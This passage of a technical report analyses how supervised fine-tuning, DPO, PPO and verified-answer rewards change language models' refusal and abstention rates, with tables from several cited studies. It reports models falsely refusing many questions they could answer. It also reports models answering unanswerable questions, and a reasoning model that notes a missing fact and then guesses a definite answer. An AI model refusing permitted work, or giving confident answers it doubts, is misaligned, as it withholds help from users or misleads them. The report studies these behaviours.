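The rise in truthful responses on TriviaQA doesn't necessarily show better self-knowledge. The SFT model falsely refuses 19.2% of all the questions, which is 43% of the ones it can answer. A model that refuses this many answerable questions can raise its truthful score just by answering more often, without getting any better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

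In the table, the SFT model answers 16% of the questions labelled unknown and the DPO model answers 30%, so the odds of answering are about 2.2 times as high after DPO. If DPO changed only the model's willingness to answer, it would multiply the odds by the same factor on the known questions. The share of known questions answered would then rise from 57% to 75%, and the model would attempt half of all the questions. To get the reported 39.3% of all questions right, it would have to be correct in 78% of its attempts, compared with 83% for the SFT model. A small drop like this is expected when a model attempts more doubtful questions. Greater willingness can therefore account for the results, though they don't rule out some improvement in discrimination between known and unknown questions.

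This is a little surprising, because the pairs favoured answers on known questions and refusals on unknown ones, which should have taught the model to answer the first group and refuse the second. Instead the model also became more willing to answer the unknown questions. One possible reason is that few of the pairs were about unknown questions. Each of those pairs needs a wrong answer from the half-trained model, and a model that already refuses most unknown questions writes few wrong answers. The pairs may therefore have been mostly about known questions, where the preferred response is always an answer. Another possibility is that the model can't tell the borderline questions apart, so training it to answer one makes it more likely to answer the others.

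Best-of-ten did better than DPO on TriviaQA, at 79.0% truthful, without any further training of the model that wrote the responses. So the half-trained supervised model was already producing many of the missing answers within ten tries, and the reward model often selected one of them over a refusal when appropriate. This fits the solution for preference training given earlier, which can only amplify responses that the supervised model already gives. It is also the experiment's best sign of real discrimination between questions to answer and questions to refuse, though this came from the reward model and the trained models recovered it only in part.

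### How the labels make a supervised model cautious

The SFT model's caution comes from the labelling rule. When Cheng and colleagues relaxed the rule so that a question could count as known with fewer than ten correct samples, fewer training examples ended in a refusal and the SFT model answered more questions. A developer can therefore lower the answering threshold with SFT alone by changing the labels.

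The labels also have to reflect what the model being trained knows. After SFT with its own labels, Llama-2-7b-chat refused 43% of the questions it knew. It refused 61% after SFT with labels made by sampling from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 81% with labels from Baichuan2-7B-chat. Truthful responses fell from 74.8% with its own labels to 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's. The Mistral and Baichuan label sets contained more refusals overall, many of them for questions that Llama could answer.

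This experiment is the closest to ordinary practice, where the person or system writing the example responses has no information about which questions the model can answer. It supports the theory's account of copied refusals. A supervised model can refuse most of the questions it is able to answer if it is trained on examples that lead it to do so.

A fourth supervised run trained on the combined labels from every version of the rule, with the intended level of confidence stated in each prompt. At its most cautious setting, this model gave truthful responses to 72.3% of Natural Questions, more than any of the preference methods. SFT therefore doesn't necessarily handle unfamiliar questions worse, at least when a correct refusal counts as much as a correct answer.

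### Invented entities, and what the experiment leaves open

The right response to questions about invented entities is always to decline, so any answer is overcompliance. DPO made no difference, with the supervised and DPO models both refusing about 98% of the questions. PPO lowered the refusal rate to 92.7%, raising the share answered from 2.0% to 7.3%. The test is easy, though, since the original assistant already refused 91.7% of these questions when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. Questions about altered entities may look strange enough for a model to recognize them as fake, unlike a question about a real but obscure composer's teacher.

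The experiment's result is hard to apply to ordinary assistants, mainly because its preference pairs rank answering above refusing when the model knows the answer. Preference data for a general assistant has no such labels, and whether its raters favour answers depends on what they notice and value. The experiment shows that preference training can undo false refusals when the data are built for that purpose.

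The team also detected refusals by looking for the fixed sentence. Without the added supervised term, the DPO model's truthful score was 66.1% instead of 77.9%, because the model sometimes failed to reproduce that sentence properly. On the invented entities it sometimes reworded the refusal, so the team had to search for a shorter phrase. A preference-trained model could therefore seem to refuse less often because it words its refusals differently.

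A smaller mismatch is that the SFT model in the table was trained on the whole labelled set, while DPO started from a model trained on half of it, so the two rows don't exactly compare a model before and after preference training. Llama-2-7b-chat is also old and small by current standards. SFT on the 70-billion-parameter version gave 80.6% truthful responses, more than any method achieved with the small one, although the larger model's labels also differed because it could answer more questions.

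### Refusing an assigned topic

If preference training makes a model answer more even when the preference pairs favor refusals, the same should happen when the refusals have nothing to do with knowledge. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*. They took harmless topics from a knowledge graph, a database that records how things are related, and trained models to refuse one topic at a time. A model trained to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans.

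One version of each model was trained with SFT on refusals for the chosen topic and normal answers for others. Another was trained with SFT and then DPO, using pairs that preferred a refusal on the topic and an answer elsewhere. The models knew enough to answer most of these questions, so the task was to learn which ones to refuse. The last column of the table, calculated from the published averages, gives the odds of refusing a question on the topic divided by the odds of refusing one on a neighbouring or broader topic. A higher figure means the model separates the two better.

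| Model | Refuses the topic: SFT, then with DPO | Refuses neighbouring topics: SFT, then with DPO | Ratio of odds: SFT, then with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.4%, 74.0% | 29.3%, 15.3% | 15, 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.4%, 49.3% | 41.1%, 10.0% | 13, 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2%, 70.2% | 30.4%, 24.5% | 11, 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9%, 58.7% | 22.3%, 9.7% | 25, 13 |

After SFT, the models refused too widely, and DPO reduced the needless refusals in every model. It also reduced the refusals that the rule called for, by 41 points in Gemma 2 9B, which a measure of false refusals alone would miss. After DPO, the smallest model separated the topics as well as before, and the other three separated them less well. Refusals of subtopics such as the Nile also fell, from 79% to 46% on average across the four models. DPO seems to have made the models more willing to answer, but no better at telling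 the topics apart.

The proportion of refusals in the training data doesn't explain the caution of the SFT models. Vasisht and colleagues used five normal answers for every refusal in SFT, and two when they added DPO. Although only a sixth of the SFT examples were refusals, the resulting model refused almost a third of the neighbouring questions. A likely reason is that these questions resemble those in the refused topic more than they resemble the rest of the training set, so the model treats them the same way.

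The team detected refusals with a list of common phrases and a length check, which agreed with human labels 93.8% of the time. This method is less likely to miss reworded refusals than matching a single fixed sentence, and its error rate is too small to explain a 41-point drop. The experiment can't show how a model behaves when it doesn't know an answer, because the researchers chose the refusals by topic.

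Other requests call for a non-answer because of the prompt itself. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CoCoNot benchmark, which includes incomplete, unsupported and indeterminate requests alongside unsafe ones. According to Vasisht and colleagues, the models in that study seldom complied with the unsafe requests but complied more with the other kinds. Overcompliance is thus common where safety isn't at stake, so it is a natural thing to check for when preference training makes a model more willing to answer.

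### Questions that an image can't answer

Questions about images can be used to compare the methods on such prompts. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 900 questions about 176 pictures. None can be answered from its picture. Some depend on context outside the frame, some have a false premise, some are too vague, and about a third are subjective or philosophical.

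The researchers sorted responses by the reason that a model gave, which a plain refusal rate hides. Another language model, Qwen3.5, gave each response one of four labels:

- an attempted answer, including a hedged one;
- an evidence-based refusal, which says that the image doesn't show enough, that the question assumes something unsupported, or the like;
- a safety-based refusal;
- a generic refusal, which gives neither kind of reason.

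Mixed responses, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt at an answer, received a separate mark. This mark is independent of the label, so a response labeled a refusal can still give the user an answer.

Each model came in an unmodified version, a version trained by SFT, and versions trained by the preference methods DPO, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) and SimPO (simple preference optimization). ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss, so the model learns to imitate the preferred response and to favour it over the rejected one at the same time. SimPO trains on pairs of responses, as DPO does, but without comparing the model to a reference model. The table gives the share of questions that each version refused without any added instruction, with the share of mixed responses in brackets.

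| Model | Unmodified | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% (1.8%) | 87.7% (27.9%) | 83.9% (33.2%) | 40.4% (2.1%) | 20.0% (2.8%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% (1.6%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 27.7% (1.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% (2.4%) | 94.9% (17.7%) | 94.2% (22.3%) | 88.7% (24.1%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

In all three models, the DPO version answers questions that the SFT version refuses, which fits the general pattern. But here the extra answers are overcompliance, because the picture contains nothing to base them on. The gap between the two versions is very large in the two InternVL3 models and small in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

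The results for ORPO count against any simple contrast between supervised and preference training. ORPO learns from preferences, yet its refusal rates are within four points of those for SFT in every model. The likely reason is its supervised term, which trains the model to copy the preferred responses token by token, as SFT does. If so, refusal rates would depend more on how much weight a training recipe puts on imitating refusals than on whether it uses preference pairs.

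DPO's effect on refusals varied so much between models that testing only one of the three would have led to wrong conclusions about the others. It multiplied the odds of refusing by about 4 in InternVL3-2B, by 1.2 in InternVL3-8B and by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Under the ideal solution, the same preferences and penalty would give the same factor for every model, so at least some of these runs must have stopped far from it. A model's initial refusal rate doesn't predict the effect, because InternVL3-8B began with more refusals than InternVL3-2B and gained far fewer.

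Some responses both refused and answered, which complicates the high scores. After SFT, about 28% of InternVL3-2B's responses were mixed in this way. Even if all of these count as attempts, at least 60% of its responses were clean refusals, well above the 40% that DPO reached with mixed responses included. The same holds for InternVL3-8B. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap between SFT and DPO is small enough that counting mixed responses differently could close or reverse it.

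### Following the same question

Suresh and colleagues tested every version on the same questions, so they could count how individual responses changed. After SFT, InternVL3-2B switched from attempting an answer to giving an evidence-based refusal on 74.0% of the questions, and from any kind of refusal to an answer on only 0.2%. After DPO, InternVL3-8B stopped answering 6.4% of the questions and started answering 1.8%, a net rise in refusals of 4.6 points. About a quarter of the new refusals were generic, so they don't show that the model had identified what was missing.

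A small change in the overall refusal rate can hide many changes in individual responses. When the models were told to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest normally, unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points, yet 21.8% of its responses changed label. The model began refusing 6.3% of the questions and began answering 7.9%. Two models with equal refusal rates may therefore refuse quite different questions, which can only be detected by comparing their responses to each question.

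Prompt instructions could raise refusal rates as much as training did. When the prompt began by asking the model to refuse if the image lacked evidence, unmodified InternVL3-2B refused 40.9% of the questions, almost exactly the rate DPO achieved without the instruction. The same instruction raised InternVL3-8B's refusals from 26.6% to 65.4%, a far larger effect than DPO had. Putting the instruction after the question instead lowered refusals by about 8 points in the InternVL3 models and raised them by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Since refusals depended this much on the prompt, they are very unlikely to be a direct measure of what the model detects in the image.

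The study's last experiment changed the models' activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the network, while leaving the training and prompts the same. The researchers recorded each unmodified model's activations at the end of each input. They averaged these separately for questions the model had refused and questions it had answered, balancing the kinds of question, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations while the model worked on new questions increased refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 points across 21 combinations of model and instruction, and the increase was statistically clear in 20 of them. Control runs that instead added a random direction, or one built from shuffled labels, did not produce a clear increase.

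So a single direction can push a model towards refusing while its weights and the question stay the same. The direction separates questions that the model declined from questions that it attempted. All of these questions were unanswerable, so nothing in the direction's construction distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It fits a general tendency to refuse better than a detector of missing evidence, although between 43% and 82% of the new refusals cited the evidence. The intervention doesn't always push towards refusal, since it also turned 2.0% to 4.9% of responses from refusals into answers.

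The same gap limits the comparison of SFT with DPO. None of the trained versions refused to describe a picture, and their scores on MMMU, a general test of questions about images, hardly changed, which rules out blanket refusal. But the study has no specific questions that resemble the unanswerable ones and can be answered from the picture, so it can't measure how well the models tell the two kinds apart. It also treats SFT and DPO as alternatives, comparing each with the same unmodified model, while in most assistants DPO comes after SFT.

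### Competence on harder and less familiar prompts

The experiments so far deliberately taught models to refuse. In general instruction training, preference-tuned models may answer more hard prompts because preference training makes them better at the tasks themselves. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) is the usual source for this idea. According to a later comparison's summary of the paper, SFT overfitted and did worse on new kinds of prompt than reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO, which gave less varied responses.

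The later comparison, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measures accuracy separately from other qualities. It appeared at a workshop of the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) started with an SFT version of LLaMA-7B and trained it further with several preference methods, including KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge whether each response was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. For summaries, they also used a separate program to check for claims that the source text didn't support.

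The test prompts in AlpacaEval were less similar in content to the training prompts, while Sequential Instructions contained harder, multi-step versions of familiar requests. The prompts for summarizing Reddit posts were the least similar of all. The table gives the share of responses that passed, first with little randomness in the sampling and then with more.

| Test prompts | SFT | DPO | KTO | PPO |
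|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training | 76.1%, 74.0% | 77.9%, 76.5% | 78.3%, 79.7% | 76.2%, 77.6% |
| AlpacaEval (less familiar) | 62.0%, 60.5% | 63.4%, 66.2% | 65.8%, 66.9% | 58.9%, 58.9% |
| Sequential Instructions (harder) | 75.8%, 75.8% | 82.7%, 85.0% | 83.9%, 85.8% | 74.5%, 75.4% |
| Reddit summaries (least familiar) | 83.0%, 75.8% | 82.8%, 81.2% | 82.9%, 80.5% | 83.2%, 80.5% |

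Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO generalise best. DPO's advantage over SFT is clearest on the harder prompts, where it gains 7 to 9 points. On the less familiar prompts, DPO gains only 1.4 points at low randomness on AlpacaEval and nothing on the summaries. Its advantage there appears mainly when the sampling is more random, possibly because preference training made the models less prone to stray. The evidence for greater competence is therefore weaker on unfamiliar prompts than on hard ones.

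PPO, the method used in the earlier work, doesn't clearly beat SFT on AlpacaEval or on the harder prompts. Its AlpacaEval result is uncertain because one table in the paper lists 59% and another implies 66%, and the SFT figure falls between the two. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the win rates in earlier studies may have reflected style or brevity as well as accuracy, which would explain why PPO looked better there.

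The paper's own measure also mixes factuality with completeness, and DPO produces long responses. On the harder prompts, the share of its responses that the judge found at least as concise as the reference fell from 57% to 31%. Some of the gain in "factuality" may come from covering more of a multi-step request, which helps the user but is not an increase in knowledge. The judge also disagreed with human annotators on accuracy in over a fifth of cases.

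Fewer non-answers explain almost none of these gains. The SFT model falsely refused only 1 to 3% of the ordinary prompts. On the harder set, that rate fell from 1.3% to 0.4% after DPO, so fewer refusals can explain at most about one of the seven points. One table in the paper lists a 60% false refusal rate for a supervised Qwen2 model, but this is probably a mistake and so is weak evidence for the general pattern. The same table lists that model as answering only 0.4% of the harmful requests in another test, which is far too low to fit its safety score elsewhere in the paper. Swapping the two numbers removes the conflict.

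Preference training sharply increased refusals of harmful requests. The SFT model answered 91% of those in the DataAdvisor test set, compared with 2.6% after DPO and 0.4% after PPO. Only the preference stage had included safety data, so the difference reflects the training data as well as the training method. Picking the best of 16 SFT responses with PPO's reward model still left 88% of the requests answered, or 74% with more random sampling. Cheng and colleagues could recover correct answers by selection because their supervised model often wrote at least one in ten tries, but this SFT model seldom wrote a refusal that could be selected.

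## Stage-by-stage tests and rewards for verified answers

The experiments above changed one stage of training and kept most of the recipe fixed. But a current assistant usually differs in pretraining and example responses from the SFT model it's compared with, and it may have gone through several rounds of SFT and preference training, as Llama 3.1 Instruct did. Many assistants also get verified-answer training at the end.

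That last stage alone could explain why an assistant answers prompts that an SFT model declined. Its plain rule rewards an admission of ignorance no more than a wrong answer, so the answering threshold is zero and the model should always guess. The best way to separate this stage's effect from that of preference training is to give the same prompts to checkpoints saved after each stage of one model's training.

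### Abstention after each stage

Kirichenko and colleagues did this with AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and has over 35,000 unanswerable questions. These are examples of its six kinds:

- answer unknown: which country will host the 2050 Olympics;
- false premise: when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*;
- out of date: the current audience score of a television series' latest season;
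- subjective: who is the most innovative contemporary inventor;
- missing context: what a university holds every February, asked about a passage that mentions no February event;
- unclear intent: when "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named.

The main measure is the share of such questions on which a model abstains. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judges whether a response is an abstention. The researchers labelled 300 responses by hand and used half to refine the judge and half to test it. The judge agreed with the labels 88% of the time. It caught 83% of the real abstentions, and 14% of the responses it flagged weren't abstentions. Its prompt also included the benchmark's label for whether the question called for abstention, which might bias its verdicts on unclear responses towards that label.

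The appendix gives averages over all the datasets for the Tülu 3 checkpoints, which start from the pretrained Llama 3.1 models:

| Checkpoint | 8B: abstains when it should | 8B: accuracy on answerable questions | 70B: abstains when it should | 70B: accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
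| After verified-answer training | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Abstention rises by 10 points from SFT to DPO at both model sizes, and accuracy rises by 9. If preference training generally caused overcompliance, abstention should have fallen. A lower answering threshold can't explain these results, because it would have reduced abstention on the unanswerable questions.

There are other reasons to doubt that the rise reflects only better judgement. Tülu 3's training data include the training split of CoCoNot, and seven of the benchmark's 30 datasets and subsets come from CoCoNot's test questions, so the models had been trained on similar prompts. DPO's longer responses also leave more room for caveats, which the judge counts as abstention. And the benchmark doesn't measure how often the SFT model left hard but answerable questions blank or needlessly refused them. DPO could have reduced those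 non-answers while increasing abstention on unanswerable questions, and both changes would be improvements.

The exception is questions with missing context, on which abstention fell sharply during SFT, before the model had seen any preference pairs. These questions make up 12 of the 30 datasets and subsets, which probably explains why the 8B average didn't rise after SFT even though abstention improved on most other kinds. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few prompts of this sort, which fits the earlier account of default responses. If nearly all the maths problems in the supervised data come with solutions, the model may learn to give a solution to anything that resembles a maths exercise. So a model that supplies a dose without asking what the dog weighs may have picked up the habit from SFT.

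Verified-answer training on maths problems and checkable instructions then lowered average abstention by 2 points at 8B and 1 point at 70B. These drops are small compared with the gain from DPO. They could also be due to chance, since they come from single training runs, although the direction is the same at both sizes. The Tülu 3 figures are therefore little evidence that preference training causes overanswering, and only weak evidence that the stage after it does.

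The Llama 3.1 Instruct models, which Meta trained with repeated rounds of SFT and DPO, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions at 8B and 64% at 70B. Their pretrained versions abstained on 44% and 49%, respectively. These results don't separate the effect of SFT from that of DPO, but the two together didn't reduce abstention.

### Doubts in the reasoning, definite answers at the end

Abstention fell much more in two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each with the ordinary assistant it was built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 3 points in one model and 5 in the other.

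The drop in abstention extended to maths, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. Llama 3.3 already solved over 97% of the answerable problems in two of the maths sets. DeepSeek R1 Distill solved slightly fewer of them and abstained much less on the unanswerable versions.

The task in one test item is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground, but the item leaves out the ladder's length and the speed of its foot. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing. It tried 5 metres, then 6 metres and other lengths, then chose 6√2 metres per second from the four options.

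In some of these cases, the model probably detects the problem and answers anyway. But doubt in the reasoning is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer, because it also appeared when the models were given answerable questions. When the judge was given the reasoning as well as the final answer, it marked more correct abstentions but also more needless ones. As the researchers raised the reasoning limit for s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, but abstention stayed level or fell.

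Part of the drop may come from the test itself. After s1.1's reasoning, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:", a cue for a definite reply that the ordinary assistants didn't get. The comparison also doesn't directly test reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 Distill learned by imitating the outputs of the full DeepSeek R1, and s1.1 learned in a similar way from written-out reasoning. Both had supervised training on responses that nearly always end in an answer, so a habit of answering could pass from one model to another by imitation alone.

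### Unanswerable problems in the training mix

A more direct test is in Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, which applied verified-answer training to four models and measured refusals before and after. The team first needed maths problems that look normal but can't be solved. They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems, and had OpenAI's o3-mini edit each one in whichever of five ways suited it:

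- delete a necessary fact;
- make a fact vague, so that "the numbers from 1 to 2015" becomes "some positive integers";
- add an impossible condition;
- ask about something the problem doesn't mention;
- delete the question itself.

The editing model could also leave a problem unchanged if no edit would be subtle enough. Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's edits to be correct. The rest were still solvable or obviously broken, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing a solvable problem. For testing, the team used 246 edited problems that people had verified, 600 unanswerable word problems from a separate human-labelled set, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from the SelfAware dataset.

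Every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training. After PPO that rewarded only correct answers, it refused 8%. All four models refused less on all three test sets after this training.

The team then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Each table cell gives the figure for plain verified-answer training first, then the figure for training with the 10% mix. The last column averages the published accuracies on five sets of solvable maths problems.

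| Model | Refuses unanswerable word problems | Refuses edited competition problems | Refuses unanswerable questions of fact | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 73% | 1%, 94% | 52.8%, 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 2%, 90% | 9%, 99% | 53.4%, 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0%, 79% | 0%, 75% | 1%, 70% | 33.8%, 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 0%, 1% | 16%, 35% | 49.4%, 47.2% |

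The repair lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points and worked well for all but the smallest model, which refused often only with a 30% mix.

A model could earn some of this reward without detecting anything. Suppose a share u of the training problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which ones. Refusing earns a reward with probability u. Answering earns one only if the problem is solvable and the answer is right, which has probability (1 − u) × p, where p is the model's chance of solving it if it is solvable. Answering therefore pays when

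p > u / (1 − u)

The threshold is about 1% when 1% of the problems are unanswerable, 11% when 10% are, 43% when 30% are, and 100% when half are. In that last case, a model that detected nothing should refuse every problem. The models did much better than that after training on a few thousand impossible problems, learning to distinguish unanswerable math problems from solvable ones. With an even mix, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on solvable ones fell only from about 55% to 45%. With the 10% mix, it refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems and still solved 88% of the ordinary ones in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

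Shi and colleagues also conclude from the questions of fact that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker, because they tested no answerable questions of fact. A model that had learned to refuse anything that isn't a maths problem would also refuse 99% of the SelfAware questions. A smaller problem is that the measure counts a refusal only if the exact phrase appears in the answer box. A model that explained what was missing without using the phrase would count as having answered, so some of the fall after plain training could be a change in format.

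### Paying for an admission of ignorance

Adding impossible problems teaches a model to refuse them, but a wrong answer to a solvable problem still scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 1/2. For comparison, they trained the same models with −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers, which lowers that threshold to zero.

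Both versions use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Under the three-level reward, an abstention scores above its group's average exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Whether training reinforces an abstention therefore depends on the model's own errors, and nobody has to label in advance what the model knows.

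The team trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows averages over all four sets when the models had no retrieved documents. R-Tuning is SFT with "I don't know" as the target for each question where all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The RLHF row shows a baseline trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of preference training.

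| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 32.1%, 53.1%, 14.8% | 22.7%, 61.4%, 15.9% |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8%, 75.2%, 0% | 21.3%, 78.7%, 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9%, 33.5%, 46.6% | 9.8%, 11.3%, 78.9% |
| RLHF | 20.7%, 57.8%, 21.5% | 21.8%, 62.5%, 15.7% |
| Verified answers, two-level reward | 36.7%, 63.3%, 0% | 28.6%, 70.6%, 0.8% |
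| Verified answers, three-level reward | 31.0%, 20.5%, 48.5% | 18.6%, 12.9%, 68.5% |

Compared with the two-level reward, rewarding abstention lowered the share of correct answers by 5.7 points in Llama and 10.0 in Qwen, and the share of wrong answers by 42.8 and 57.7 points. With retrieved documents, correct answers fell by 7.8 and 10.3 points and wrong answers by 28.9 and 35.5. The models therefore lost one correct answer for every 3.4 to 7.5 wrong answers they avoided. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not for a user who can easily check answers and wants as many right ones as possible.

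The SFT and RLHF rows show the reverse of the pattern this report tries to explain. The model trained on true answers never abstained, while the RLHF model abstained on 16% to 22% of questions, as Schulman and Goldberg's argument predicts when the supervised data contain many facts the model doesn't know. R-Tuning uses the same training objective as SFT but different target responses, and it raises Qwen's abstention rate from zero to 79%. In these tests, whether an SFT model abstains more than an RLHF model depends on the SFT model's target responses.

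In the same study, Wei and colleagues also tested the models trained on CRAG on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which are quite unlike CRAG's factual questions. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of them. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, close to the original assistant's 83.0%. These results look very much like the pattern, but much of the difference between the two models was in competence, not in willingness to use what they knew. The model trained by SFT on true answers never abstained and solved just 16.3%, so supervised training on CRAG seems to have damaged the ability to do arithmetic. The R-Tuning model got about a quarter of its few attempts right, and many of its refusals may have been appropriate for a model that could no longer solve the problems.

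The team also varied the reward for abstaining, which allows a check on the threshold formula. On CRAG with retrieved documents, Llama gave these results:

| Reward for abstaining | Predicted threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rises with the reward for abstaining. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 turned 9.7 points of answers into abstentions. Of these, 6.1 points (63%) had been right, which is within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 removed 8.6 points of answers, of which only 1.1 points (13%) had been right, below the predicted range of 25% to 50%. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly but its size only roughly. These are net changes between separate training runs, and some questions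 probably moved the other way.

### Asking for what is missing

An "I don't know" doesn't much help the dog's owner, who needs to be told that the model can't answer without the dog's weight. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewarded the model for explaining what was missing. On unanswerable prompts, the model received 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if its explanation matched a reference, as judged by a small verifier model. On answerable prompts, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a refusal.

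The team trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with SFT on 4,600 worked examples, then with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems were unanswerable ones from Shi and colleagues' dataset. On the main test, the model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training, and it refused with a correct explanation on 55.1% of them. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and false refusals rose from 18.8% to 20.4%.

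Liang and colleagues describe this as preserving performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model. But the same training without the unanswerable prompts reached 67.5% accuracy with 0.5% false refusals, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points. If the two versions were equally competent, the abstaining model would have correctly answered about half of the questions it falsely refused. The version trained without unanswerable prompts refused just 4.4% of the unanswerable questions, which is the usual effect of rewarding only correct answers.

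Changing the penalty for false refusals mostly changed how often the model refused overall. Without the penalty, it refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones. The full penalty reduced these rates to 68.1% and 20.4%. In both cases, the odds of refusing an unanswerable question were about eight times the odds of refusing an answerable one, so the model separated the two about equally well. With half the penalty, the ratio was about six, which suggests that it varies a good deal between runs. Reinforcement learning as a whole did seem to help the model separate the two, since the ratio was about five after supervised fine-tuning alone.

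A purely supervised version, trained on solutions that a much larger model had written for the same problems, refused 78.4% of unanswerable questions and 24.1% of answerable ones. It answered 47.1% of answerable questions correctly, 10 points less than Abstain-R1. Its refusal rate on those questions was less than 4 points higher, so most of the difference must come from more wrong answers.

The main test's questions came from the same datasets as the supervised examples and the same source as the reinforcement learning problems. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%, and false refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

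### Rewarding an honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

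c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probability forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². With a 30% chance of being right, a model averages a reward of 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.4 if it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and deliberately giving a bad answer to be certain that it is wrong would not raise its reward.

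The team trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and "other sets" is the average over six question sets not used in training.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
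|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Verified answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on HotpotQA and not at all on the other sets. This loss is much smaller than with the abstention rewards, because the model never has to withhold an answer. Ordinary verified-answer training made calibration worse on the unfamiliar sets, though the comparison is a little unfair, since that model had to state its confidence at test time without having been trained to do so.

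In a separate run on maths problems, Damani and colleagues began with a short round of SFT on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell markedly. They suspect that the SFT caused the model to lose some of what it had learned earlier.

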